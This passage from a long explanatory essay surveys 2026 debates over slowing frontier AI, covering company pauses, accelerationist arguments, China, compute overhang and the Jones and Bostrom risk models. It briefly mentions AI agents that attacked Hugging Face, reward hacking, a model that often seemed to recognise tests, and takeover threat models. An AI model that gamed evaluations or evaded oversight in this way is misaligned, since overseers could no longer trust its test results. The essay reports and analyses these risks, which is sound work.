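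The company has also put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wants to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. If it is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

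Constantin reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, and that this has delayed some launches. The company moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to working on alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior researchers.

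None of this binds other companies, and Anthropic could reverse it at any time. Only a law would change that. A law is a little more likely now, since Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but the White House may be unreceptive to any bill, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

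On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They say that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. Companies would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

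According to Reece, a software developer, Anthropic's Amodei worries more about how fast AI improves, while OpenAI worries more about how much smarter than people AI should be allowed to get. If the only rule were a speed limit on improvement, a company could eventually build a system of any intelligence, and if the only rule were a ceiling on intelligence, it could reach that ceiling as quickly as it liked.

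OpenAI suggests defining the ceiling by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, reverse the sign and take the exponential. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, provided that everyone uses the same text. It is also relevant to safety, because OpenAI found a link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning. But perplexity is mainly useful for comparing models with one another. It is a poor guide to how a model compares with a person, which the proposed ceiling depends on, and it can miss abilities that a model gains in later training.

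Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That criticism is about right if each company decides for itself when to raise a limit, but too harsh if an outside body decides. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want the laboratories to agree on the limits among themselves. Agreement may come slowly. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman had recently taken his staff through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will soon learn how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

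In the meantime OpenAI, like Anthropic, has shown that it will sometimes hold back its own work, as it did over Astra in August.

### Whether to trust the companies with the brakes

The companies that propose to slow down also profit from AI. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, eleven days before Amodei's second essay. They briefly fell below their offering price of $83, then rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning of the essay, according to Reuters figures quoted by Michael Parekh's newsletter. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers and would like Anthropic to publish the perplexity of its models. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the race and would probably sell fewer if the race slowed. Each company's preferred rules tend to suit its own position, though these interests don't prove that anyone is insincere.

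David Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, argues that companies should not police themselves. Amodei agrees in principle, and Stanton reports his warning that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. Amodei intends his voluntary measures as first steps towards a law. Until Congress passes one, though, most oversight is self-policing, and the public has to rely on the companies' own accounts of how well it is going.

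Mowshowitz's criticism is more fundamental, because he doubts that Anthropic should be in the race at all. Amodei calls his strategy a race to the top, in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors then copy them. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

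Mowshowitz considers that admission damning. He thinks that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that even the best practices are "still woefully inadequate". Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to stay true to its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Mowshowitz replies that it has done so only sometimes. The record is hard to judge because nobody can observe how fast or how carefully the other companies would have worked if Anthropic had never existed.

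Other critics suspect that the calls for caution are a business strategy. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, often by supporting rules that only established companies can afford to follow. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, suspects Anthropic of this and has dared the companies to slow down voluntarily if they mean what they say. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A requirement to admit embedded evaluators would also be easier for Anthropic to meet than for competitors that haven't started admitting them.

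But several of Amodei's positions are odd for a company seeking protection. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has noted that he has repeatedly argued that regulation should spare smaller companies not working at the frontier. He wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. He also says complying with the law should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Companies that write their own rules usually ask for the opposite on both points. A limit on the most advanced models also falls hardest on whoever is ahead, because everyone else can use the time to catch up.

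Anthropic has partly met the dare to slow down voluntarily. It has delayed a model by at least six weeks and kept its newest systems out of its own capabilities research for two weeks at a time. Yet its waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants in law, a gap Reuters attributes to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace with competitors. Sacks could fairly take this as a sign that the company becomes less cautious when caution hurts its business. The July signatories also predicted this, writing that no company could easily slow down alone. A legal waiting period would at least make Anthropic's rivals wait as well.

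## The case for building AI as fast as possible

Not everyone who rejects a slowdown wants to speed up. David Sacks asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. On that view, the companies set the pace. An active accelerationist would instead have the government use its money and powers to make AI arrive sooner. The two camps borrow each other's arguments, but the arguments rest on different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the rest.

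### The accelerationist movement

The movement for active acceleration, called effective accelerationism or e/acc by its members, began online in 2022. The name is a play on effective altruism. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The founders argued that evolution and markets both favour systems that capture and use more energy. They reasoned that more intelligent systems do this better, so people should help the process along.

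Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI, brought similar ideas to a much wider audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). The manifesto describes markets and inventions as feeding each other in an endless upward spiral. It opens with "We are being lied to", and the lies it alleges include claims that technology takes jobs, harms health and threatens the future. A writer at 404 Media replied that Andreessen was attacking a strawman, since most reasonable people like technology in the abstract. Gizmodo mocked the wider community around these ideas for wanting to remove every guardrail from technological development, whatever the consequences.

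Critics now apply the label to people who want something quite different from building AI as fast as possible. The mathematician Olle Häggström applied it in 2026 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and called their position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Amodei later called for slower frontier AI development, in September of that year, and Bostrom favours a pause at the end of development.

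### The cost in lives

Andreessen's moral argument is that AI could prevent a great many deaths, so people who hold it back share the blame for those who die in the meantime. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and he called the deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He similarly argues that free markets lift people out of poverty and are the best support for new technology, so a rule that holds back either one keeps people poor for longer.

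Bostrom gives the most careful recent version of the case, which is surprising because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the worry about AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a heart patient who may die during an operation but will certainly die without it. Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people a day and will eventually kill everyone now alive. Bostrom therefore objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, since someone who declines to play roulette walks away unharmed and humanity has no such option.

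He supports this with a simple calculation. Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a well-behaved superintelligence could cure ageing, so that everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, then launching it raises life expectancy whenever

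(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below about 97%.

The 97% figure is the risk of extinction at which the average number of years breaks even, not a risk that Bostrom recommends taking. An average can also mislead, because a gamble that almost certainly kills everyone can still raise the average if the unlikely good outcome lasts long enough. The threshold depends heavily on how many years superintelligence is assumed to add. If it only extended people's remaining lives from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33%.

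The calculation also counts only people alive now, as Bostrom states. Anyone who cares about future generations should accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, whereas a delay would only postpone the cures. Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best course is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

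A more practical reply is that a pause on frontier training could leave most medical AI unaffected. Dan Hendrycks would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold. According to Constantin, he also says that frontier companies other than Google earn their money from coding and so have hardly anyone working on medicine, with one employee or none at some companies. If Hendrycks is right, a pause would harm patients less in the near term than Andreessen's language implies. But this reply does not apply to Bostrom's argument, because the cures he expects depend on a general superintelligence that no narrow model could replace.

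Some people add that if AI development were paused, it might never recover. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investors' momentum drives AI and that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter". But in *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks people are unlikely to forget about anything so useful.

Despite these replies, the humanitarian argument still gives a reason to take the harm of delay seriously. It does not show that anyone should hurry, because that depends on how likely the launch is to go wrong and how much safer a delay would make it. Andreessen's charge of murder assumes that AI will save more people than it kills, which his opponents dispute.

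### Staying ahead of China

The Trump administration wants to build AI quickly mainly because of competition with China. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Sacks helped to write, describes a race in which the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan aims to actively speed up development through faster permits for data centers and an order to agencies to remove rules that get in the way. A person can accept this argument without believing that AI will be good for the world, as long as they think that somebody will build it and that the United States should do so first.

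Trump's statements shifted during the autumn. On September 13, the day after the laboratory heads endorsed a slower pace, he told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". He said the country could have some guardrails but did not describe any, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). His main concern was keeping the American lead, "because whoever wins AI wins". On September 24 he said he expected no guardrails from his talks with Xi. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and adding that China took the same position. Five days later he signed the voluntary White House Accord.

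Trump sounded more open to rules in a television interview on November 8, after his party's losses in the midterm elections. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

Eleven days later, Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) notes that only days before, the US had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. At the same meeting, Xi called for the US and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

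The two presidents nevertheless agreed that day to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The agreement does not clearly contradict Trump's speech, because he can accept minimal rules and still oppose robust ones. Throughout the autumn he was more willing to discuss guardrails than to risk the American lead for them.

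One reply is that a lead helps a country only if the country can protect it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, made this point as a private citizen in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his view that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models' weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while AI systems were still rapidly improving it, and American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going badly wrong.

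The AI Futures Project takes the rivalry with China seriously but favors nearly the opposite policy. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American development would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and it would then proceed as slowly as possible without losing.

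Neither reply refutes the national argument. If China would keep racing regardless, and if the winner could control what it built, falling behind would be dangerous. But that is a reason to keep a lead, and going faster than the lead requires adds risk for little benefit. If the United States is ahead "by a lot", as Trump says, it has some time to spare.

### Learning by building

Engineers often say that nobody can make a technology safe before it exists. OpenAI has long followed a version of this idea, which it calls iterative deployment. The company releases a model, watches how people use and abuse it, fixes what goes wrong, and applies the lessons to the next model. Its testers cannot anticipate everything that millions of users will try. Accelerationists conclude that slowing development would also slow learning, including about safety.

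The claim that researchers learn most from the strongest models has a good deal of truth to it. Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on similar grounds. Even someone who greatly fears superintelligence can agree with the claim. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades. But in *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) also describes a fallback in case the race continues, a surgical pause in which careful companies would stop just in time to do alignment research with AI systems on the brink of superintelligence.

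In Alexander's fallback, however, the companies stop when they reach that point and spend the time on research. Faster development leaves less time to study each model, and some testers were already complaining about this in July. A company that releases four models a year instead of two has twice as many to learn from, but half as long to study each one before the next appears.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three abilities that developers of advanced AI need. He works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.

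- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer development or hold it back when safety requires it.

Releasing models and fixing them can improve the first two, but it does little for restraint, which companies and governments have to prepare before they know they need it.

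Some lessons may also be impossible to learn in time. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) warns that the answers may not come until it is too late. Companies hope that AI systems will speed up safety research enough to find the answers first. Lifland doubts that, even with this help, the companies are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

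These objections refute the general claim that building AI faster makes it safer, but not the narrower claim that safety researchers need strong models to study. That narrower claim is a reason not to pause too early.

### Doubts about a sudden leap

Much of the urgency about slowing AI development comes from the fear of runaway recursive self-improvement. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this is fairly unlikely soon. He explained why in a November 27 discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

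Erdil doubts that a software-only singularity is likely soon. In this scenario, AI systems get better at research and use chips and data far more efficiently, which produces still better AI systems, while the supply of chips stays fixed and the supply of data not generated by AI stays roughly fixed. For an explosion, this loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before stalling, perhaps compressing ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak and gives it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

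The loop could stall because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same computers. Each improvement could also be harder to find than the one before.

Erdil is not sceptical about AI in general. When Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu in 2025, they were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and they discussed why artificial general intelligence might take another three decades. Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. By next year, he expects AI to be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

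He concludes from this that it is too early to pause. Patel's subtitle for the episode suggests one reason: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." That is an objection to pausing now, not an argument for speeding up. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a sensible plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence is likely to require a global treaty.

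Kokotajlo replies that today's limitations will not last. AI systems still need far more data than people do to learn something, but he expects such weaknesses to disappear quickly once AI does the research. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Patel has argued for the past year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Yet he expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

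All of these are forecasts, and none of them refutes Erdil's. But his forecast gives accelerationists only limited support, because his own figure, a 10 to 20% chance of a decade's progress in six months, is high enough to justify preparing for it. Someone could accept his forecast and still want to build the means to slow down now, for use later. The forecast also weakens the argument about China. "Whoever wins AI wins" makes most sense if the winner gains a sudden and decisive advantage, and a rival that gets a few months ahead gains much less if progress is gradual.

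### Who would hold the power

Some opponents of a slowdown worry mainly about who would enforce it. In a Paris speech in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a huge established company asks for safety rules, people should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Sacks similarly suspects Anthropic of seeking rules that would benefit itself. Rules can also protect large companies from competition even if nobody intended that.

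Ben Goertzel, who has spent years promoting AI that no single company or government controls, opposes the slowdown for a different reason. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), he calls Amodei's proposal "dubious" and Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis "extremely incorrect". Someone who shares his view of the danger has little reason to accept any new concentration of power to avoid it.

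Others fear the government more than the companies. Max Hodak, for example, warns of a surveillance state. The worry has some basis, because officials in the department that Sanders and Casar propose would decide which companies may develop advanced AI, and they could use that power to reward their friends.

The government can already intervene forcefully without such a department. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, recalls that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too. An administration that opposes robust regulation was evidently willing to use its power over particular companies. This supports the fear of arbitrary government, but it is also a reason to prefer published rules to case-by-case decisions by officials.

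The main problem with this argument is that leaving AI development unrestricted can also concentrate power. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, and the first to automate its own research might leave all the others behind. If Christiano is right about what such a system could do, its owner might become more powerful than the government, and citizens would have no way to vote that owner out.

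Lawmakers can also reduce the danger by exempting small developers, requiring independent review of the regulator's decisions and setting an expiry date for the rules. Surveillance is harder to avoid. Inspecting the largest data centers would not involve spying on ordinary people, but as training methods improve, fewer chips will be needed to produce the same dangerous model, and inspectors would have to watch more and more sites. Hodak's objection is therefore strongest against a ban with no end date, and much weaker against a short pause or a speed limit on a handful of companies.

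## What a delay would buy and what it would cost

On September 3, Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in AI development and quoted Dwarkesh Patel's description of the AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Patel answered that a pause right then would increase the risk of an AI takeover. He asked, "Pause to do what?" and wrote that anyone who proposes a pause should have a clear reason, though it might become important to pause at some point.

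A delay makes AI models safer only if people use the time to lower the risk. It is worth having if that reduction outweighs the delay's downsides, and both can be roughly estimated.

### What the time would be for

According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel would support a pause to make sure that the AI systems about to start an intelligence explosion were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors. That implies waiting to pause until such systems exist or nearly do. He also warned that a global pause would be hard to sustain and that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating in the meantime. An early pause that collapsed could leave the world with the same unsolved problems and far more hardware, which might make a takeover more likely.

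How early September 2026 was depends on whose forecast is right. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate AI research in 2027. If it does, Patel's moment was at most sixteen months away, and governments would need much of that time to agree on rules. If Ege Erdil's median date of 2040 is closer, most of the systems worth studying do not exist yet.

Dario Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals failed on the same question. He says the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like running experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if they had an extra year or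 two before models reached critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment.

This answer is better than most because it specifies both the work and the models to do it on. But it also supports a full pause, which Amodei opposes, since researchers could study the same models during one. He objects to a pause for other reasons, mainly authoritarian rivals and lost benefits.

A delay of a year or two may not be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Paul Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks, where a model scores well without doing its task, will help with the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel's summary of their interview. He hopes that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.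 If he is right, a short delay would mostly make the next few models safer. That would still help, because those models would be doing the alignment research on their successors.

Researchers had a version of this argument in the 2023 debate on pausing. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, said that theoretical work done before interesting AI systems existed had led the field into dead ends that still confused it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Filan replied that some of that work had held up, including parts of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Nobody settled the point, but even Filan's side has reason to prefer a pause after useful models exist.

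Dan Hendrycks gave a more modest list in November. During his indefinite pause, companies would close jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour), and help patch critical infrastructure, Constantin reports. Most of this would protect people against misuse of existing models. It would do less to prepare for a superintelligence, but engineers know how to start the work and can tell whether they are making progress.

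A very short pause might not provide any extra time. Several participants in the 2023 debate thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a six-month ban on such runs would have had little effect.

### Overhang

Patel's remark about accumulating infrastructure refers to a problem that people in the field call overhang. If chips and methods improve during a pause, companies could quickly build more capable AI once it ends.

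How capable a model a company can train depends on how much the company spends, how much computation each dollar buys, and how much its methods get out of each unit of computation. Researchers call the product of these three quantities effective compute. Suppose, using round numbers chosen for illustration, that each year companies spend 2.5 times as much, chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods get 3 times as much out of the same computation. Effective compute then grows 10.5-fold in a year (2.5 × 1.4 × 3) and about 110-fold in two years.

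Without a pause, a company might take that 110-fold increase in four steps, each model having a little over three times the effective compute of the one before. Testers would see every model, and engineers could fix what went wrong before the next one. If governments instead banned large training runs for two years, the size of the increase after the ban would depend on what else they stopped.

| What stops for two years | What keeps growing | Increase available on resumption |
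|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | Chips, spending, methods | About 110 times |
| Training runs and growth in spending | Chips, methods | About 18 times |
| Training runs and research on methods | Chips, spending | About 12 times |
| Training runs, research and growth in spending | Chips | About 2 times |

In the worst case, companies would make one jump after the pause to the level of capability they would have reached by then anyway. The world would miss out on the intermediate models, which could have revealed problems early, while those problems were still small. But people would have had two more years to prepare, so a pause with a large overhang can still be worthwhile if they prepared well.

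The rows are less distinct in practice. A ban on large runs would also slow research on methods somewhat, because researchers would have fewer big models to test ideas on. If methods improved twofold a year instead of threefold, the increase in the first row would fall from 110-fold to 49-fold.

Exempting inference from a pause, as Hendrycks and the AI Futures Project both would, makes the pause cheaper and easier to accept, but it also makes the overhang larger. Companies would keep earning money from customers and spending more on chips to serve them. As soon as the pause ended, they could switch many of those chips to training.

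According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano would instead stop work on algorithms until both alignment and security are good enough to continue. In the example above, methods are the largest of the three factors, so halting research on them would shrink the overhang more than freezing spending would. Halting this research would matter even more if Kokotajlo is right that software alone could advance AI a long way on a fixed supply of chips, because a ban on large training runs would then leave the most dangerous activity legal. But inspectors would find this research much harder to detect than a data center, since a small experiment with a new training method looks much like ordinary engineering.

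Lifland's estimates show how much the kind of delay matters. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by six weeks but is continuing its research. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that this will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. If Anthropic instead waited 14 days before letting each new model help with AI research, and did so throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The waiting period has a larger effect because it interrupts the loop in which models improve their successors, while the six-week delay interrupts only one training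 run. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a group that favours a long slowdown.

Governments could also make the jump smaller by lifting the pause in stages. If a regulator let each new model have at most three times the effective compute of the last, companies would need five steps to use up a 110-fold increase. At three months a step, that would take fifteen months, during which testers could examine four intermediate models. The regulator would have to keep to this schedule while companies had hardware they were not allowed to use fully and any rival that had ignored the pause was catching up.

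Bostrom points out that if a pause lasted until ordinary consumer hardware could run a dangerous model, nobody would be able to enforce rules on such models.

### The break-even point

Bostrom and Marc Andreessen both treat deaths as the main harm of delay. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. In a world of a little over eight billion people, that is a yearly death rate, D, of about 0.75%.

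Suppose that AI, if nobody delayed it, would avert a share s of those deaths. A delay of T years then costs the lives of a fraction s × D × T of the people now alive. If the delay also lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, each percentage point saves, on average, 1% of the people now alive. So for them the delay pays if it lowers that probability by more than

s × D × T.

If AI would avert half of all deaths and the delay lasts two years, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.75% × 2, or 0.75 percentage points. At that threshold, the delay would be expected to save about 62 million lives and lose about as many.

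A person who puts the risk of extinction at 10% would therefore want the two years to bring it down to 9.25% or lower. That is a fairly small reduction if safety research works at all, and much smaller than the one Amodei hopes for. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should refuse the delay, because even removing all of the risk would not make up for the lives lost. If overhang made the eventual launch more dangerous, people would die during the delay and the risk of extinction would also rise. The result therefore depends on how much the delay changes the risk, which cannot be worked out from a high estimate of the risk alone.

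The share s is the shakiest of the calculation's simplifying assumptions. An s of 0.5 would require AI to avert half of all deaths worldwide from the day it arrived. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of general intelligence would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach everyone. With s at 0.1, the threshold for a two-year delay falls to 0.15 percentage points.

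The formula counts lives and ignores how long they last. Most people who die in a given year are old. If averting such a death adds ten years of life, while extinction takes 40 from the average person, the threshold drops to about 0.19 points. This adjustment no longer applies if AI can cure ageing, because an 80-year-old could then gain as many centuries of life as anyone else.

Counting future generations lowers the threshold much further. If there will be nine future people for every person now alive, and they matter equally and lose nothing from a two-year delay, then extinction is ten times as bad and the threshold is 0.075 points. With a longer future, the threshold approaches zero.

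That reasoning assumes humanity will survive the wait. In 2023 Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at around 20%, but he thought that without AI there was more than a 50% chance that people would be dead or in steep decline within a century. He was most worried about engineered pandemics. Spread evenly over the century, a 50% chance is about 0.7% a year, which would make even a short delay risky. But Alexander expected these dangers to take a few generations to become acute, and concluded that short, carefully designed pauses could still improve the odds a great deal.

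The possibility that a pause never ends, by contrast, raises the threshold. A permanent pause would forgo every death that AI could have prevented among people now alive, rather than two years' worth. Suppose the starting risk is 10% and AI would otherwise have saved half of everyone now living from dying of age or disease. A 1% chance that the pause is permanent then raises the threshold for a two-year delay from 0.75 to about 1.2 percentage points, and a 5% chance raises it to about 2.9. These figures already allow for a permanent ban removing the danger along with the cures. The concern remains when future generations are counted, because a permanent ban would deny them the cures too.

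### The models of Jones and Bostrom

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with an AI system that makes everyone 10% richer for each year it runs, but has some chance each year of killing everybody. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

v < g / δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today, since Americans consume around $40,000 a year each and economists value a year of life at around $250,000.

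At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, so society should not run the AI at all. At 1%, g/δ is 10, and society should run it until rising incomes have pushed v from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, at a rate Jones considers more realistic, society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction.

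He then considers a single gamble, in which society either adopts the AI and faces the whole risk at once or never adopts it. If the value of extra money declines at the faster rate, raising growth from 2% to 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite wealth raises that limit only to 7.1%, because there is a ceiling on how much good money can do. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%. The limit is higher because longer life does not lose its value as extra money does, and people can weigh it directly against the chance of dying.

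In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can push it above 90% if AI also lengthens lives, because every later generation would live longer too. The higher figure depends on adding up well-being across all generations and treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject the second assumption, and they would accept less risk.

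These limits compare adopting AI with never having it, so they do not show that anyone should adopt it now. A 20% risk is below Jones's 29% limit, but if two years of safety work would reduce it to 15%, waiting gains five percentage points and loses about 0.75. Jones says he left this option out and that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the original calculation. With the corrected code, some pause is best under certain assumptions. Jones has since studied how much society should spend on reducing the risk, in a 2025 paper listed in the slides for Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

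Bostrom's newer paper goes beyond Jones by treating the launch date as a choice. Much of it rests on the rule that waiting another year makes sense as long as it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than it raises the risk from other dangers. An earlier and simpler model, Binder (2021), *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used the same rule. Binder found that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole to accept, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more.

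When the initial risk is low, Bostrom finds it best to launch immediately, or after a couple of months if safety work is going exceptionally fast. Higher risks justify longer waits, usually of less than ten years. Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch, because either the work is soon done or waiting would achieve little. If the risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

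Bostrom's figures make waiting look more harmful than the break-even formula does, mostly because of the death rate. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and face the same risk of dying every year, which gives a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual 0.75%. This difference can reverse the advice. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the best time to launch is within a year at the higher death rate, but more than ten years away at the lower one. The lower rate is better for a pause of a year or two, but it becomes too low for longer pauses because the people now alive will grow old and die at a higher rate.

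In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of general intelligence but have not yet released it. They would make very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, until the easy problems ran out. This reasoning underlies "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and often supports a pause of some months or a few years, which matches Patel's preference for pausing late. But the conclusion depends largely on the assumed burst of progress, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

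In Bostrom's model, developers can also run safety tests and launch only when the results look good enough. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a very dangerous one fails most of them. Real tests may be less informative, because a dangerous system could pass a test it recognised. Claude Mythos 5.2 often seemed to recognise tests.

Both authors note that no single launch date suits everyone. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for one with better odds. Jones makes a similar point about income: people with low consumption gain more from growth and would accept more risk to get it. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country has the most to gain from waiting. Grandparents, though, may care more about their grandchildren's odds than their own.

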